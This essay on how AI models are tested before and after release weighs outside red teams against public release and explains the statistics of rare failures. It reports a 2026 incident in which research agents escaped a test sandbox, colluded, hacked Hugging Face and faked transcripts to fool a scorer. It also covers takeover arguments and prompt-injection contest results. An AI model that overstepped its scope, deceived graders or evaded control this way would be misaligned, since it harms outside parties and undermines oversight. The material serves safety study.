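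**Action on reports** is the condition that testers can do least about. OpenAI met it when it patched ChatGPT Agent in one day, but not when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update after expert testers had felt uneasy. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Even if OpenAI is right about the reasons, other employees may now hesitate to tell outsiders where to look for problems.

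### Testers look where developers point them

Critics of limited access doubt that testers will find failures the developer has not thought of, because the developer usually decides what they examine. In 2025, for example, METR reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI was about to let anyone download and modify. OpenAI asked whether the experiments showed how dangerous a malicious person could make the model, and it gave METR guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope. METR made 17 recommendations but described the scope as "intentionally narrow".

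The 2026 agreements still limit what outside assessors examine. METR's first assessment inside OpenAI covers one large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

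Singh and colleagues note that red teams in other fields often uncover gaps in an organisation, and that researchers examined how routine practices contributed to the Challenger space shuttle disaster. A tester who only types prompts cannot discover that a company ignores warnings.

Supporters reply that developers can give testers an open brief and recruit different kinds of people. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as "open-ended testing" in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. The teams still don't choose the subject. METR has somewhat more freedom inside the training run, where it can set its own priorities. It has even more at Anthropic, where it can report on incidents and company practices as well as models.

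Recruiting several teams with different backgrounds helps too, since Anthropic says no single research team can explore every useful test. Developers could check how well these measures work by letting testers choose the topics for part of each engagement. They could then count how many failures the testers had found before users reported them.

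## The view that the gravest failures come before release or allow no second try

Supporters of broad release and supporters of chosen testers both treat release as the point when outsiders begin to bear a model's risks. A third view is that a dangerous model can do harm earlier, while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. Some people who hold this view also think the worst possible failure would leave nobody able to apply its lesson. If they are right, the choice between testers and the public matters less than it seems.

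The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence about harm before release. They are much weaker evidence about failures that allow no second try, because any incident people can cite is one they survived. The claim about such failures depends on argument and on comparisons with other kinds of engineering.

### Models that stay inside the company

In a 2025 report on internal deployment (a developer's use of its own models), Apollo Research predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first, and maybe only, inside the companies that built them. Research talent is AI companies' scarcest resource, so a company with a model that can do research has a strong reason to use it to develop the next model, out of sight of competitors and regulators. Apollo worried that a misaligned system doing this work could escape human control, or that a small group could use such systems to gain power without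 outsiders noticing.

Failures are also more dangerous and harder to see in internal use than in a public product. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), staff may run a differently configured version of the model, give it privileged access to company systems and use it for high-stakes work. When a public product goes wrong, people complain and the company often improves it, but internal use produces no public complaints. Most legal duties begin only when a developer releases a system to outsiders.

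This is awkward for supporters of limited access. Holding a model back protects customers, but if staff keep using it, the company spends longer running its strongest system with very few people watching. Outside testers can help only if they are allowed to examine how the company itself uses the model, as METR can at Anthropic. Receiving a copy of the model for two weeks is not enough.

### How the Hugging Face break-in unfolded

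OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI never meant to release it, so neither a public launch nor an early-access programme would have revealed its faults.

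The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. Some tasks were impossible because they required files the agents could not reach. Instead of stopping, a few agents looked for other ways to get the files. On 12 May, one left a note on a shared internal service asking whether any other agent had what it needed. The table shows what happened next, according to OpenAI's technical report.

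| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both in late May |
| 26 June–4 July | Took administrator control of the shared service during a test of hacking skills; their activity then caused an outage | After an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it need not stop |
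| 5–7 July | | Security staff took the service offline and added protections, and testing resumed |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | An alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it made the connection with Hugging Face the next day |

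On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had therefore found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another company to store material for the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

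Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board that together sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

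OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never took part. A test of that size is almost a small deployment. Agents that were supposed to work alone divided up the work and took on one another's goals, which a few testers, each watching a single agent, would probably have missed. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A tester who asked one of them whether it should break into another company might well have got a reassuring answer.

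OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their remit excluded the training runs in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of those events. Platformer points out that the company did not have to publish so much detail. Other developers could have had similar incidents and kept quiet, so a count of known cases partly reflects how candid each company is.

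Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. These signals weaken the case for broad release, because discovery wasn't the only problem. Some employees had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but in July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not understand the significance of the message board. Neither more users nor another red team would have fixed that.

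OpenAI has since tightened its rules. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If staff had treated the alert of 27 June this way, they might have stopped the test two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

### Tests that reach other people's computers

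Other organisations had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). As with Anthropic's sandbox tests, the rate is a poor guide to how customers' agents behave.

These cases suggest that a test that can affect the real world exposes outsiders to the model, even if the developer has released nothing. Supporters of limited access often object that broad release harms people who never chose to use the product. The same objection applies to such a test, perhaps more strongly, because customers have at least accepted some terms and can stop using the product, whereas nobody asked Hugging Face or its users whether they wanted to take part in OpenAI's experiment.

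The conclusion does not cover every test. A specialist who types questions into a chatbot puts no bystanders at risk, and a hacking test on an isolated machine should put very few at risk. But a developer can be wrong about whether a machine is isolated. OpenAI had given the agents in its July tests no direct internet connection, but they got out through the service that supplied them with software packages, using previously unknown flaws. A rule against testing on the live internet would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had believed that the test was sealed.

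More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. OpenAI ran its hacking tests with some safeguards off to learn the most that the models could do. This is useful to know because an attacker who steals a model or gets past its safeguards will face fewer restrictions than a customer. But it means developers run some of their most capable agents with fewer safeguards than the public product has, on tasks that require breaking into software.

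### The same incidents as a success for private testing

People who favour chosen testers can argue from the same record that serious failures can be found without public release. Developers and one outside company found these failures without a broad release. After July, OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed its most advanced training runs and changed how it monitors tests. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion, but hundreds of millions of people did not first have to use a faulty product.

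OpenAI also argues that its public products would have been much safer than the versions in the test. After the break-in, OpenAI created an evaluation to measure how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. Running the model with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. If these findings hold up, developers mainly need to extend existing protections to internal work.

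The evaluation results probably make the remedy look easier than it is. OpenAI designed the evaluation after it knew what had gone wrong, and its technical report describes related results as preliminary. It had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at spotting this sort of behaviour. A known attack is easier to catch than the next one, which may look quite different.

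Agents also tried to falsify the records testers rely on. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained successfully faked passages, although each alteration was small. The agents were trying to deceive the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached an answer. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different records. Either way, reading transcripts is one of the main advantages insiders have over the public, and it is much less useful if a model can edit them.

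The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for private testing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. In September it dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Exceeding authorised scope was also the central fault in July, but this time OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted on it before the public had the model.

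This decision does not refute the concern about internal use. Shelving a release keeps a model away from customers, but the company may still train it or let employees use it. OpenAI's newer requirement for a separate safety review before staff use is meant to address that gap, and it may matter more than the review before public release. One shelved model also does not show how many others with the same fault passed the same tests, perhaps because they detected that they were being tested.

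The incidents of 2026 therefore support part of the third view. They show that agents can do serious harm before release, and that decisions about containment and monitoring then matter more than who gets early access. But people stopped the activity and fixed the flaws they had found. Because the incidents involved agents with tools, they have almost no bearing on wrong medical answers or emotional dependence on a chatbot, where harm usually begins when someone uses the product.

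### A failure with nobody left to learn from it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much bolder claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human. The book's companion page, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes the problem as getting useful work from such a system reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

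Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why people might have only one chance to align a superintelligence. A misaligned one could escape from its developer's computers and spread across the internet like a virus, after which nobody could unplug it. Methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on the first try with a system that could escape in this way.

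Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) sets out the reasoning at length. It can be put in four steps:

1. At some level of capability, AI could kill everyone if something went sufficiently wrong.
2. People can learn only from experiments that they survive, so all their evidence must come from systems or situations below that level.
3. Those conditions differ from the dangerous ones in ways that matter. In particular, a weaker AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot win, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could.
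4. The first attempt above that level therefore depends on a generalisation that nobody has been able to test, and a serious enough mistake ends all further attempts.

Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten. The person may be the same in both cases, but a smart thief would return the ten dollars and wait for the chance to steal the billion.

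His other examples come mostly from war and spaceflight. NASA's Mars Observer flew for 330 days and then lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked slowly during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had experience with earlier probes, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months in zero gravity.

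The Viking 1 lander's designers allowed for mistakes by making it possible to update the software by radio. In November 1982, an update intended to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody could send another update. Developers who plan to release a model, find its faults and patch them also depend on keeping the ability to make corrections. A system that could copy itself elsewhere or take over its developer's computers might remove that ability.

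If the argument is right, neither chosen testers nor the public can solve the problem. Staged release would not help, because the danger would already exist when the first twenty partners got the system, and probably when the developer first ran it. A red team could examine weaker models for years without observing the condition that matters. Yudkowsky concludes that no wise person would try to build superintelligence with anything like present methods.

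### How much earlier failures can teach

Critics usually accept that some failures would be final but think people can learn a great deal beforehand. The LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay quotes several researchers' objections to earlier versions of the argument. Paul Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach researchers "a lot about alignment". Sam Marks suggested that AI systems might try to deceive people before they could do it competently, giving developers some chances to improve their methods. Joe Carlsmith pointed out that people still learn from failures that do not destroy them.

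Yudkowsky grants that NASA learned from earlier probes and that Mars Observer would have done worse without them, but for him the question is whether people will have learned enough. In a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a divide between failures that people can observe and learn from and one that "kills the observer". Approaching that divide gradually does not remove the need to generalise from the first kind of failure to the second.

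The disagreement is therefore about how much the lessons from weaker systems will carry over. One participant in the LessWrong discussion says the essay offers no argument that could determine this, which seems correct. Space probes show that good engineers can fail despite careful tests, but not how similar next year's AI will be to this year's. Another participant notes that Germany also had only one try in 1940 and succeeded. Having a single attempt makes failure more serious but doesn't by itself make it likely.

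A third participant describes the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people can correct it. This version is probably the most useful for developers because they can measure some of it. In July 2026, agents took about five days to go from a new message board to deep access inside another company's systems. OpenAI took another week to find out that its models were responsible. People could still catch up because the agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent goal of avoiding shutdown.

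The July incident also partly supports Marks. Agents tried to falsify their records before they could do it well, and OpenAI found that they were highly explicit about these attempts in their written reasoning, so investigators could read the plans and learn from them. But OpenAI had to look back through the records to see how the behaviour had grown during training. Developers will get the chances Marks hoped for only if they notice such attempts while models are still this bad at hiding them, and nobody knows how long that will last.

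## How many conversations it takes to see a rare failure

For failures that people can survive and learn from, the dispute between supporters of broad release and supporters of chosen testers is partly about arithmetic. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, and that what happens in one conversation has no bearing on the next. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The failure therefore appears at least once with probability

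1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of not seeing it in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, a developer needs that chance to fall to 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so n has to be about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three and mostly use it in reverse. If n conversations contain no failure, they can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n.

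If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, the developer needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. A thousand testers who have 50 conversations each produce 50,000, which gives the developer a 5% chance. A service with 100 million conversations a day reaches three million in about 43 minutes and produces about 100 cases of the failure daily.

| Failure rate | Conversations needed for 95% confidence | Chance of appearing in 50,000 test conversations | Average cases in 100 million conversations |
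|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 39% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.05% | 1 |

A modest group of testers should catch nearly every failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but will probably miss any that is ten times rarer. Even the service in the last row, which averages one case a day, has only a 63% chance of producing a case on a given day, because some days have several and others have none.

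The table flatters the testers, since one person's 50 conversations tend to resemble each other. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, makes the equivalent point about collecting butterflies: a collector catches a batch each day, and it is more plausible to treat the days as independent than the individual insects. If a fault affects only speakers of a language that one person in 10,000 uses, a thousand randomly chosen testers have a 10% chance of including even one such speaker, however long each of them spends with the model. (Testers and early users are not randomly chosen either, which is a separate problem.)

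### Failures that nobody recognises

Someone also has to notice the failure. If it occurs in a fraction p of conversations and the person who meets it recognises it with probability r, the chance of at least one recognised case in n conversations is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. The developer needs about 3/(pr) conversations for a 95% chance.

A common failure can therefore go unnoticed as easily as a rare one. Suppose a chatbot gives a plausible but wrong answer about combining two medicines in one conversation in 1,000, and one reader in 10,000 realises it is wrong. Then pr is one in ten million. The 50,000 test conversations would contain about 50 wrong answers, but the chance that any tester notices one is 0.5%. The public service would give 100,000 wrong answers a day, and about ten people would notice, some of whom would not report it. For a harm that no single conversation reveals, r may be zero,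 and then no number of conversations is enough to find it.

Chosen testers have fewer conversations than the public, but they can make up much of the difference by recognising more of the failures they see. Suppose that pharmacists test the model and recognise half of the wrong answers, while ordinary users recognise one in 1,000. The pharmacists' 50,000 conversations are then equivalent to 25,000 in which the user would spot any wrong answer, and a day of public use is equivalent to 100,000. This reduces the public's advantage from 2,000 times to four times. These recognition rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find, but the example shows why the number of users alone is a poor guide to how much a developer will learn.

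Developers can also have an AI model screen conversations, which raises r but creates false alarms. If the model wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 and the failure occurs once in a million conversations, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

So far p has described a failure that the developer could name. Supporters of broad release worry more about failures that nobody has named. Ecologists have useful methods for estimating how many of these remain, because they also have to judge from a limited sample how many species they have missed.

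The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018) cites. It estimates the probability that the next observation will belong to a type not yet seen:

(number of types seen exactly once) / n

We can see why this works by removing one conversation from the sample. If its type of failure appears nowhere else in the sample, the failure would be new to someone who had seen only the other conversations. The share of conversations for which this is true is the number of types seen once divided by n.

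Suppose testers find 40 types of failure in 50,000 conversations, and 20 of those types appear only once. The estimated share of conversations that contain a failure of a type the testers missed is then 20/50,000, or 0.04%. If the public's conversations resemble the testers', that is about 40,000 of the 100 million conversations on the first day. The estimate is useful before a launch, but it doesn't show whether those failures come from one type that occurs 40,000 times or thousands of types that occur a few times each. It also doesn't show how harmful they are.

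Predicting the number of new types is harder. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Good and his colleague Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ...) and predicts 75 new species.

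For a second sample t times as large as the first, the formula multiplies the count of types seen once by t, the count of types seen twice by t², and so on. It works well when t is at most 1. For larger t, the powers of t grow so fast that a few frequently seen types dominate the estimate. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, cut the sum off at a random point and averaged over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. They proved that the modified formula predicts reliably for t up to the order of log n, where n is the size of the first sample. They also proved that no method that has to work for every possible distribution of types can extend this range by more than a constant factor.

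The natural logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, and the usable factor shrinks as the developer asks for more accuracy. One day of public use would be 2,000 times the size of the test. For log n to reach 2,000, the number of test conversations would have to be 869 digits long.

This is the best mathematical argument for broad release, but it applies only to a forecaster who assumes nothing about how common the different types are. Eriksson describes what an extra assumption can buy. If the frequencies of rare types follow a power law, a pattern in which types become steadily more numerous as they become rarer, a forecaster can look much further ahead. The forecast is then

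(types seen so far) × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

where α is the share of the types seen so far that appeared only once. In the invented example α is 0.5, and the formula predicts about 1,750 new types on the first day. If 16 types had appeared once instead of 20, it would predict about 800. So four observations more or less change the forecast by a factor of two, and that is if the power law holds, which nobody has established for failures of AI models.

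Eriksson also describes a case in which earlier catches don't help predict what the next expedition will find. If all the animals live in one cave, the expedition finds either all of them or none. A universal jailbreak is a bit like that cave, since whoever finds it gets a whole class of harmful answers at once.

### What software engineers found

Conventional software has the same problem. In a 1984 study of IBM's large systems, Edward Adams found that more than 60% of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A customer with one machine would almost certainly never see a given one of these faults, but across 5,000 machines, each fault would appear about once a year.

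Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance comes from a small number of frequent ones that appear early in a program's life, partly because every fix can introduce new faults. Derek Jones notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020) that Adams's study is one of the few on faults to include usage figures, which IBM had because it charged by machine use. Lists of AI incidents usually lack such figures.

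If AI failures are distributed in the same way, a small early release will expose the faults behind most bad conversations but miss many very rare ones. That is good enough for a chatbot that occasionally garbles a recipe. Adams's reasoning is much less reassuring when a rare failure is also severe, or when somebody can trigger it on purpose.

More recent work concerns fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it crash. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* framework treats each input as a catch and the parts of the code it runs as species. The Good–Turing estimate is zero if testers count only errors and have found none. Counting harmless discoveries as well gives them an estimate above zero, which *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

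The bound can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which 99 runs of a program leave four pieces of code that have run only once, for an estimate of 4/99, or 0.04. The hundredth run then enters a rarely used branch and reaches about a thousand new pieces. The estimate jumps to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They fix this by counting the runs that reached code no other run reached, instead of counting the pieces of code, which gives 3/100. On real programs, the median error of their version was a fifth of the original estimate's.

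AI developers could borrow the method, but they would have to decide what counts as a new type of conversation, because conversations have no fixed set of types to cover the way a program has a fixed set of code. A developer who sorts conversations by topic will get a different estimate from one who sorts them by what the user is trying to do.

### Forecasting from near misses

Under the rule of three, a harmless reply counts as a pass whether the model was nowhere near giving a dangerous answer or would have given one on one try in 200. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, use these differences in probability to try to predict from a small test whether a failure will appear in a deployment hundreds of times larger, even if the test contains no failure.

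Their method has four steps:

1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that this prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. The tester can sample many replies and count, or read off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which spreads out the tiny values so that they are easier to compare.
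3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release. The score at that point, converted back, is the forecast for the worst prompt among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the largest values in a big sample behave in one of three standard ways, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail forms a straight line on such a plot.

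The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. An AI model without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 prompts for each chemical or topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The longest extrapolations were to sets of prompts almost 1,000 times larger than the sample used for the forecast.

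The probabilities being forecast ranged over many orders of magnitude. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the simpler one did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer more likely to release a model that is worse than it looks.

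These results mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but leaves out every other wording of the same dangerous answer. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, on a smaller set of tests. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single prompt was particularly dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of getting at least one harmful reply is 63%.

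The method gets past the log n limit because it solves an easier problem, estimating how often a behaviour will occur when its user has already named the behaviour and assumed a shape for the tail. It cannot reveal that people will ask a chatbot for racist role play if nobody thought to test for that.

The forecast also requires the test prompts to come from the same distribution as the prompts after release. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it is false. They suggest drawing prompts from past usage or a small beta test. But people's habits change, and attackers adapt to each new model, whereas the simulated attackers in these experiments wrote all their prompts without seeing any replies. The forecast is also based on ten data points, so a different sample of test prompts can shift it considerably. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily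 conversations would mean extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking would take millions or billions of prompts.

Step 1 was difficult in practice because measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. If the unsafe version produces a certain reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. By the basic formula, 500 ordinary samples would have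 only a 5% chance of containing a reply that rare.

Angell and colleagues also show that a test can miss many failures if it asks each question only once. They put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five small models that anyone can download. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

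An AI judge decided which replies were harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 50,000 would still report a harmful reply to about 18% of the questions, which is roughly the Olmo figure. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, but they did not find that mistakes explain the result. Still, a search for very rare failures needs a judge whose error rate is lower than the failure rate.

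Paraphrases written by another model also often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even though they weren't designed to elicit one. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who tests only one phrasing of a question therefore learns little about how often other phrasings would produce harmful answers.

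Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case on prompts they had set aside, and the forecasts matched the results well. This was an easier test than Jones and colleagues' test. The unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the set used for the estimates, and because the paraphrases were split at random, both sets would have contained versions of the same questions. The work was also limited to small models giving single replies without tools. Still, it strengthens the case for limited access, because the method needs the model's weights. A developer can share these with trusted testers, but users of a commercial chatbot never see them.

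### Searching for a failure or measuring its rate

A good red team tests where the model is likely to fail instead of sampling conversations at random. The 3/p formula from the rule of three still holds, but p is now the testers' own success rate. If one in 200 of their attempts succeeds, they need about 600 attempts to be 95% sure of at least one success, even if ordinary users would hit the same failure once in a billion conversations.

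For the same reason, their results don't show how often users will encounter the failure. CAISI's combined attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so anyone who knew it had about a 97% chance of succeeding within five tries. The test couldn't show whether a customer's chance of stumbling on the same combination was one in a million or one in ten billion.

Importance sampling avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly how much more likely they have made each reply, and can divide by that amount. Nobody can make the same correction for a human red team, because that would require knowing how likely an ordinary user is to type a particular prompt. For an elaborate attack, that probability is too small to measure, and it changes with what people are sharing online.

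A similar uncertainty remains when a red team fails to break a model. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rule of three would put the chance of success on the next attempt below one in 1,000, but only for the same team using the same methods. Other testers may still succeed, as Amazon researchers did when they found a way round Fable 5's safeguards despite the long testing before its launch.

Even for a single team the rule is unreliable, because testers improve as they learn from near misses. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) describes the same effect, which it calls adaptive bias, in fuzzers that build new inputs from the most promising old ones. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, so the usual estimators, which assume a constant chance, substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusted them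 might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

Jones and colleagues note that an automated search for bad behaviour may turn up examples too rare to occur in practice, and may miss common ones because it searches in the wrong place. A developer who fixes every failure the search finds, however rare, may make the model refuse more harmless requests without making it much safer.

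Not knowing how often a failure occurs among ordinary users matters a great deal for wrong medical answers, because the harm grows with the number of people who receive one. It hardly matters for a universal jailbreak, because attackers are also searching for one, and once someone posts a working method, its use can rise from almost zero to thousands of times a day. Finding the jailbreak before attackers do is therefore more useful than estimating how often people would come across it by chance.

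The two approaches work best in sequence. A red team finds a failure and describes it precisely enough for a judge to recognise, and the developer then measures its elicitation probability on prompts that resemble real use. Past conversations are the obvious source of such prompts, but replaying 100,000 of them can't be relied on to show a failure that occurs less often than about three times in 100,000.

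## What contracted testers, bug bounties and public contests find

A red team's results can show how much effort it takes to cause a failure, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. Public contests provide the fullest record of that effort because their organisers log every attempt, including failed ones. Bounties and contracted tests more often produce a list of findings or a single headline result.

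### Public contests

At the DEF CON conference in August 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to try to make chatbots misbehave. Later contests have lasted for weeks, paid cash and focused on agents. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI as its main sponsor and several AI developers as co-sponsors. The models acted as agents in 44 fictional scenarios, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. An attack succeeded if the agent broke a rule it was given, for example by revealing another patient's records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), software or a panel of AI models judged the submissions, and entrants who disagreed could eventually appeal to people at AISI.

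Gray Swan's next big contest on agents covered only prompt injections. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). Entrants had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer, which is often all a user reads.

| | Contest of spring 2025 | Contest published in March 2026 |
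|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

By the rates for individual models in Gray Swan (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks best in 2025 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B worst. In the later contest, Claude Opus 4.5 did best and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also gives an average success rate of 12.7% for 2025. That figure cannot be successes divided by attempts, but the paper's breakdown is still useful for comparing routes of attack. Entrants succeeded 27.1% of the time when they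 hid instructions in material the agent read, and 5.7% when they typed to it directly.

Each success cost only a few dollars, but many of the 62,000 successes exposed the same faults. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were only 968 combinations to break, and the later contest had at most 533. The organisers chose every target beforehand, so a contest like this finds new ways to cause failures that somebody has already listed, and is much less likely to find a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. In 2025, entrants broke every model and produced every listed behaviour, so the useful result was how hard each model was to break.

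### A few entrants do most of the work

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 busiest entrants, about a tenth of the total, made roughly 88% of the attempts and 88% of the successful attacks. Their attempts succeeded about as often as everyone else's, so their large share of the successes mostly reflects persistence.

More skilled attackers find attacks that work more widely. The researchers looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five. Each of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios came entirely from one person. One of these groups worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A developer would learn more from that entrant than from hundreds of people who each broke one model once.

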